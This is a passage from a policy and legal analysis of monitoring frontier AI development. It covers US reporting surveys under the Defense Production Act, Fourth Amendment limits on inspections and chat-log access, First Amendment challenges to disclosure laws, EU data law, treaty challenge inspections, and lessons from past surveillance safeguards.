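| H100s running for 100 days | Power | Years until they are enough, at 3×, 6× or 16× a year | Where inspectors would have to look |
|---|---|---|---|
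| 29,000 | 38 MW | Enough now | Dozens or hundreds of large data centres |
| 2,900 | 3.8 MW | 2.1, 1.3 or 0.8 | Mid-sized data centres as well |
| 290 | 0.4 MW | 4.2, 2.6 or 1.7 | Thousands of small data centres, including those of universities and ordinary firms |
| 16 | 21 kW | 6.8, 4.2 or 2.7 | Single racks of computers |
| 1 | 1.3 kW | 9.4, 5.7 or 3.7 | Individual computers, including some in homes |

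The dates in the last two rows are probably too early, because Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved much more slowly for small runs. But a new method could make all the dates too late.

At the top of the table, inspectors would deal with a small number of rich companies that already have lawyers and security staff. For clusters of 290 chips, they would be visiting organisations that have nothing to do with frontier AI, nearly all of them innocent. Barnett accepts that monitoring smaller clusters makes tracking harder and more intrusive. He suggests that if training moved onto the internet, service providers might look for suspicious patterns of data, or intelligence agencies might search for the projects. Both would mean examining the communications of people who own no AI chips.

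Barnett thinks governance based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single gaming card could train a dangerous model. The remaining options would be close to preventive surveillance. A leaked or published model could put a government in the same position without any further progress in algorithms, because it can run on a few chips, or sometimes one.

A government that refused to go that far could still use the time between a large developer reaching an ability and everyone else getting it. For hacking, that gap is now about half a year if a company publishes a comparable model as soon as it can. Software companies can fix many faults in that time if someone tells them what the new model can do. Preparing for a new germ could take longer, so the government would need to act before the developer finished training.

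## What the law would have to permit and forbid

A government that wants to act before a developer finishes training a model needs a legal right to know that the training is under way. In the United States, an agency can compel a company to answer questions only if Congress has given it that power. The agency must also respect constitutional limits on searches, forced speech and the taking of property, and Congress can't waive those limits.

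### The authority to ask

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives US presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to survey companies about what they can produce. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to use this power for a compulsory survey of advanced AI models and large computing clusters, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024).

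The department ran a pilot in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and on tightly connected clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, including their plans for the next six months. A satellite can already find a cluster of that size, about 100,000 H100s. The plans would have been more useful because officials would have learned of a training run before it started. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* adds that the reports would have covered cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

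Using a defence law for this was open to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that much of the order dealt with wider social harms, such as discrimination and job losses. The act is also weak. Refusing to answer a survey carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and the fine is far below those in the AI Incident Reporting Act. Officials also could not have used the survey power to stop a training run that a survey showed was dangerous.

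According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule never took effect. The rescission left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so a later president could order a new survey while the act remains in force.

Biden's order also told cloud companies to keep records on foreign customers, including those training large models. That part relied on emergency powers, and Biden justified it to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* by citing a declared national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Such an emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and it is a poor basis for rules about American customers.

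Trump's June 2026 executive order makes cooperation voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, but the president withdrew it, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but missing the deadline would not be illegal.

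A statute would have to supply what these orders lack: a lasting duty to report, a right to inspect, penalties large enough to matter to a rich company, and a power to act on what inspectors find. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals that would do much of this. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft) and the revised FRONTIER Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released.

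Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. No other federal agency could suspend a model, which would prevent a repeat of Anthropic's nineteen-day shutdown.

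In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for rules on frontier models, but says the scope and timing of those rules are uncertain. Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

### Inspecting a business

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the register to police, by five votes to four, because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral official to review a demand before they faced a penalty. The hotels accepted that the city could make them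 keep the register.

Congress could easily avoid this problem in an AI law. An agency can demand records with an administrative subpoena, without suspecting a crime, as long as the company can challenge the subpoena before a judge. If surprise matters, inspectors can get a warrant without telling the owner. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a safety inspector can get a warrant by showing that the site was chosen under a neutral plan, even without evidence of a violation. That rule suits random audits of data centres.

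Inspectors can sometimes enter without a warrant if an industry is "closely regulated". In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car scrapyard. It excluded hotels partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Supporters of inspection could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk. Developers could reply that nobody has supervised AI closely for long enough to make the industry comparable to mining. A bill that relied on this exception might fail in court, and requiring a warrant instead would delay inspectors by little more than a few hours.

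U.S. officials don't need a warrant to count a data center's cooling fans from the air. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that photographing a chemical plant from the air was not a search. Homes have much more protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police had searched a man's house when they pointed a thermal camera at it to detect the heat of lamps for growing marijuana. If dangerous training ever moved into homes, the same rule would apply to inspectors looking for the heat of computers.

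### Reading users' conversations

Chatbot users store their conversations on a company's servers, and American law once gave such records little protection. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes the rule from a 1979 case, *Smith v. Maryland*, that people have "no legitimate expectation of privacy" in information they voluntarily give to others. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this rule to phone companies' records of where a suspect's phone had been over 127 days, and the police generally need a warrant for such location records.

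The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining the records was a search, even though the police had asked for only a short period.

Much of the Court's reasoning would also apply to chatbot conversations. The Court compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. It also rejected the argument that users had given up their privacy by turning the service on. The ruling doesn't mention chatbot logs, and WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that only five justices joined the majority opinion. Still, police who want someone's chatbot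 conversations should now expect to need a warrant.

The Court left open whether a warrant covering everyone near a building can be specific enough. A warrant for the logs of everyone in a country who asked a chatbot about explosives would raise the same question.

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so OpenAI can screen conversations without a warrant. This could change if Congress made screening compulsory. The Supreme Court applied the amendment to private railways that tested their crews for drugs under federal rules in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), though it upheld the tests as a safety measure. The federal law on child abuse images avoids the problem by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to search for them. A duty to report dangerous users could work the same way, but a company could then avoid reporting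 by ending its screening.

### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have begun using it to challenge transparency laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a twelve-topic summary of the data used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

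Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose a product. A state can compel such speech if the rule directly serves a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. This test is much easier to meet than the one for political speech. Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. They had not ruled by 28 November.

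The Ninth Circuit's decision earlier that month on two climate laws may be a better guide. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But the court found that the state probably could not make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish assessments of the risks climate change poses to them. The assessments required predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

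By this reasoning, California could probably require a developer to publish how much compute it used, how a model scored on a test, or whether anyone had stolen the model's weights. A published estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk assessments. Parts of SB 53 may therefore be open to challenge, although a state has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing investors. The climate ruling is not final, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that one of the three judges would have blocked even the basic emissions reports.

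Some defenders of free speech support disclosure laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued in a brief in the xAI case that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

Requirements to report confidentially should be even safer from legal challenge. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's free-speech challenge to a requirement to file reports that only the regulator would see. If courts follow this approach, it will be easier to require disclosure to officials than to the public, the opposite of what Brin wants.

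### Code, weights and research papers

A ban on publishing weights would raise the question of whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

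The case for protecting model weights as speech is probably weaker than the case for protecting source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what their author meant. But researchers study weights, and no appeals court is known to have decided whether they are protected. A limit on training compute would be easier to defend, since it restricts how companies use their chips rather than what they publish.

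The draft treaty's ban on some AI research would be much harder to defend if it stopped scientists from publishing. American courts almost never allow the government to prevent publication in advance, and the nuclear precedent that the treaty relies on is weak. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the restriction was lawful.

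### Trade secrets

xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation. Its training data are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about safety data that a pesticide maker gave to the government. The Supreme Court held that publishing data which officials had promised to keep secret could be a taking. It was not one if the company had handed over the data knowing that officials might publish them.

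A new AI law could make some disclosure a condition of selling a model, but officials couldn't safely publish secrets they had collected under a promise of confidentiality. Reports that stay inside the government raise few trade-secret problems unless somebody leaks them.

### Europe's limits on data

European data-protection law covers information about people, so it has little effect on a register of companies' chips or a report on a training run. It matters much more for chat logs. A company that keeps them must have a lawful reason, collect no more than it needs for a stated purpose and delete them when it no longer needs them.

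Governments face legal limits too. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that member states could not impose such general retention to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it made an exception for a serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, if the retention order is temporary and a court or independent body can review it.

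Those cases were about records of who contacted whom, when and from where, whereas a chat log also reveals what a person said. In *Schrems* (2015) the court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. A law that gave an agency routine access to everyone's chatbot conversations would therefore almost certainly fail, however grave the threat.

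Reporting particular users is easier to reconcile with European law. The Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the police if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. It isn't settled how far these rules apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

### Inspecting another country

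A country has to admit foreign inspectors only if it has agreed to or if the UN Security Council imposes inspections, as it did on Iraq. The United States, China and Russia can each veto such a decision, so any foreign inspection of their data centres would depend on a treaty they had accepted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the boldest inspection clause of any major arms treaty. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not:

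1. The treaty's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority of its 41 members.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country.
3. The host must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival, where they can watch the exits and check vehicles leaving.
4. The host must give them some access inside within 108 hours of their arrival.

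Under "managed access", the host may protect its secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers, and letting inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it isn't hiding a violation. An AI treaty could use the same idea. A host might cover the screens but let inspectors read serial numbers and re-run a sample of work in a sealed cluster.

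The timetable would suit AI less well. A host could keep inspectors out of the building for at least five days after the first notice. Guards at the gates could stop anyone from driving away with thousands of chips, but someone could still send a model's weights out over a cable. An AI treaty would need to give inspectors the right to monitor or cut the site's network connections as soon as they arrived.

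No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in nearly three decades, though inspectors have made thousands of routine visits. A government that requests one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and it risks facing a request in return. The clause may still deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

The American law that implements the convention weakens it further. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a warrant based on probable cause that a violation has occurred. The president can also refuse any inspection he thinks may threaten national security. If an AI treaty had the same exception, either superpower could keep inspectors out of the data centres its rival most wanted to see.

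### Which proposals could go ahead

Courts have ruled on few of these proposals, so the table's verdicts on American law are predictions.

| Proposal | Outlook | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | Lawful now | Industrial sites have little protection from view |
| A survey like the one in 2023 | Probably lawful now, if a president orders it | Whether a court accepts the defence purpose |
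| Location checks on exported chips | Existing export law probably allows them; the pending bill would require tracking | Host countries must agree to inspections |
| Register of chips inside the United States | Needs a statute to be permanent | Few constitutional problems if it covers only hardware |
| Inspectors at developers and data centres | Needs a statute | The owner must have access to a judge, or the inspectors a warrant |
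| Confidential incident reports | Needs a statute for a national duty | Facts are safer than predictions |
| Approval before a model's release | Needs a statute | Whether publishing weights counts as speech |
| Duty to report dangerous users | Needs a statute | Whether companies must also search for them |
| Ban on publishing AI research | Would probably fail | The rule against stopping publication in advance |
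| Routine official access to everyone's chat logs | Would probably fail | *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* |
| Bostrom's freedom tags | Would almost certainly fail | They would search everybody, including at home, without suspicion |

### How well safeguards have worked

Where monitoring needs a statute, the statute could also limit what the monitor does. Published thresholds make rules predictable but also easier to evade. Some Americans avoided the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash by splitting their payments into smaller amounts, until Congress made this a crime in 1986. A compute threshold would need a similar rule to stop developers from avoiding it by dividing one training run into several smaller ones.

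Warrants work only as well as the judges who check them. Google received 982 demands for data on phones near a crime scene in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie*. The trial judge thought the warrant in that case plainly violated the Constitution but admitted the evidence under an exception for police who act in good faith. The procedure Google had worked out with the police did more to protect bystanders. Google withheld names until officers had narrowed their search, then identified three people.

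A legal limit on reusing data can hold for years, although legislators can remove it. Germany's motorway toll system records lorries' journeys, and the law bars the police from using the records. Detectives looking for a driver who had spent years shooting at other vehicles so had to set up their own number-plate cameras, and they caught him in 2013. By contrast, the US Congress suspended the confidentiality of census returns during the Second World War, and the Census Bureau gave officials information about where Japanese Americans lived.

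When custody is divided, the monitor has to ask somebody else for each record. After Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, telephone companies kept the records and the agency requested those linked to approved targets. It still received more than 151 million records in 2016 from orders covering 42 targets. In 2018 it admitted that it had received records it had no right to, and deleted everything it had collected under the new system.

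Google has gone further with location records, which it has stored on users' own devices since July 2025. It told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer demands for data on everyone near a crime scene. Developers could do the same in inspections by keeping their own training records and giving inspectors only hashes. This approach would work badly for chatbot conversations, because a company that couldn't read them couldn't notice someone planning an attack.

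Independent reviewers need protection from the people they review. The board that investigated the telephone programme helped end it, but in January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving too few to conduct official business. The Government Accountability Office, which would check the FRONTIER Act's auditors, reports to Congress, so it is more independent of the president.

Expiry dates force legislators to vote again on a monitor's powers, but legislators also need to know how those powers have been used. Congress renewed Section 215 several times between 2006 and 2011, while the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records under it was secret. It banned the bulk collection only at the next deadline, after Snowden's leak, and let the power lapse in 2020. An expiry date in an AI law would therefore work best if the monitor had to publish, before each vote, how it had used its powers.
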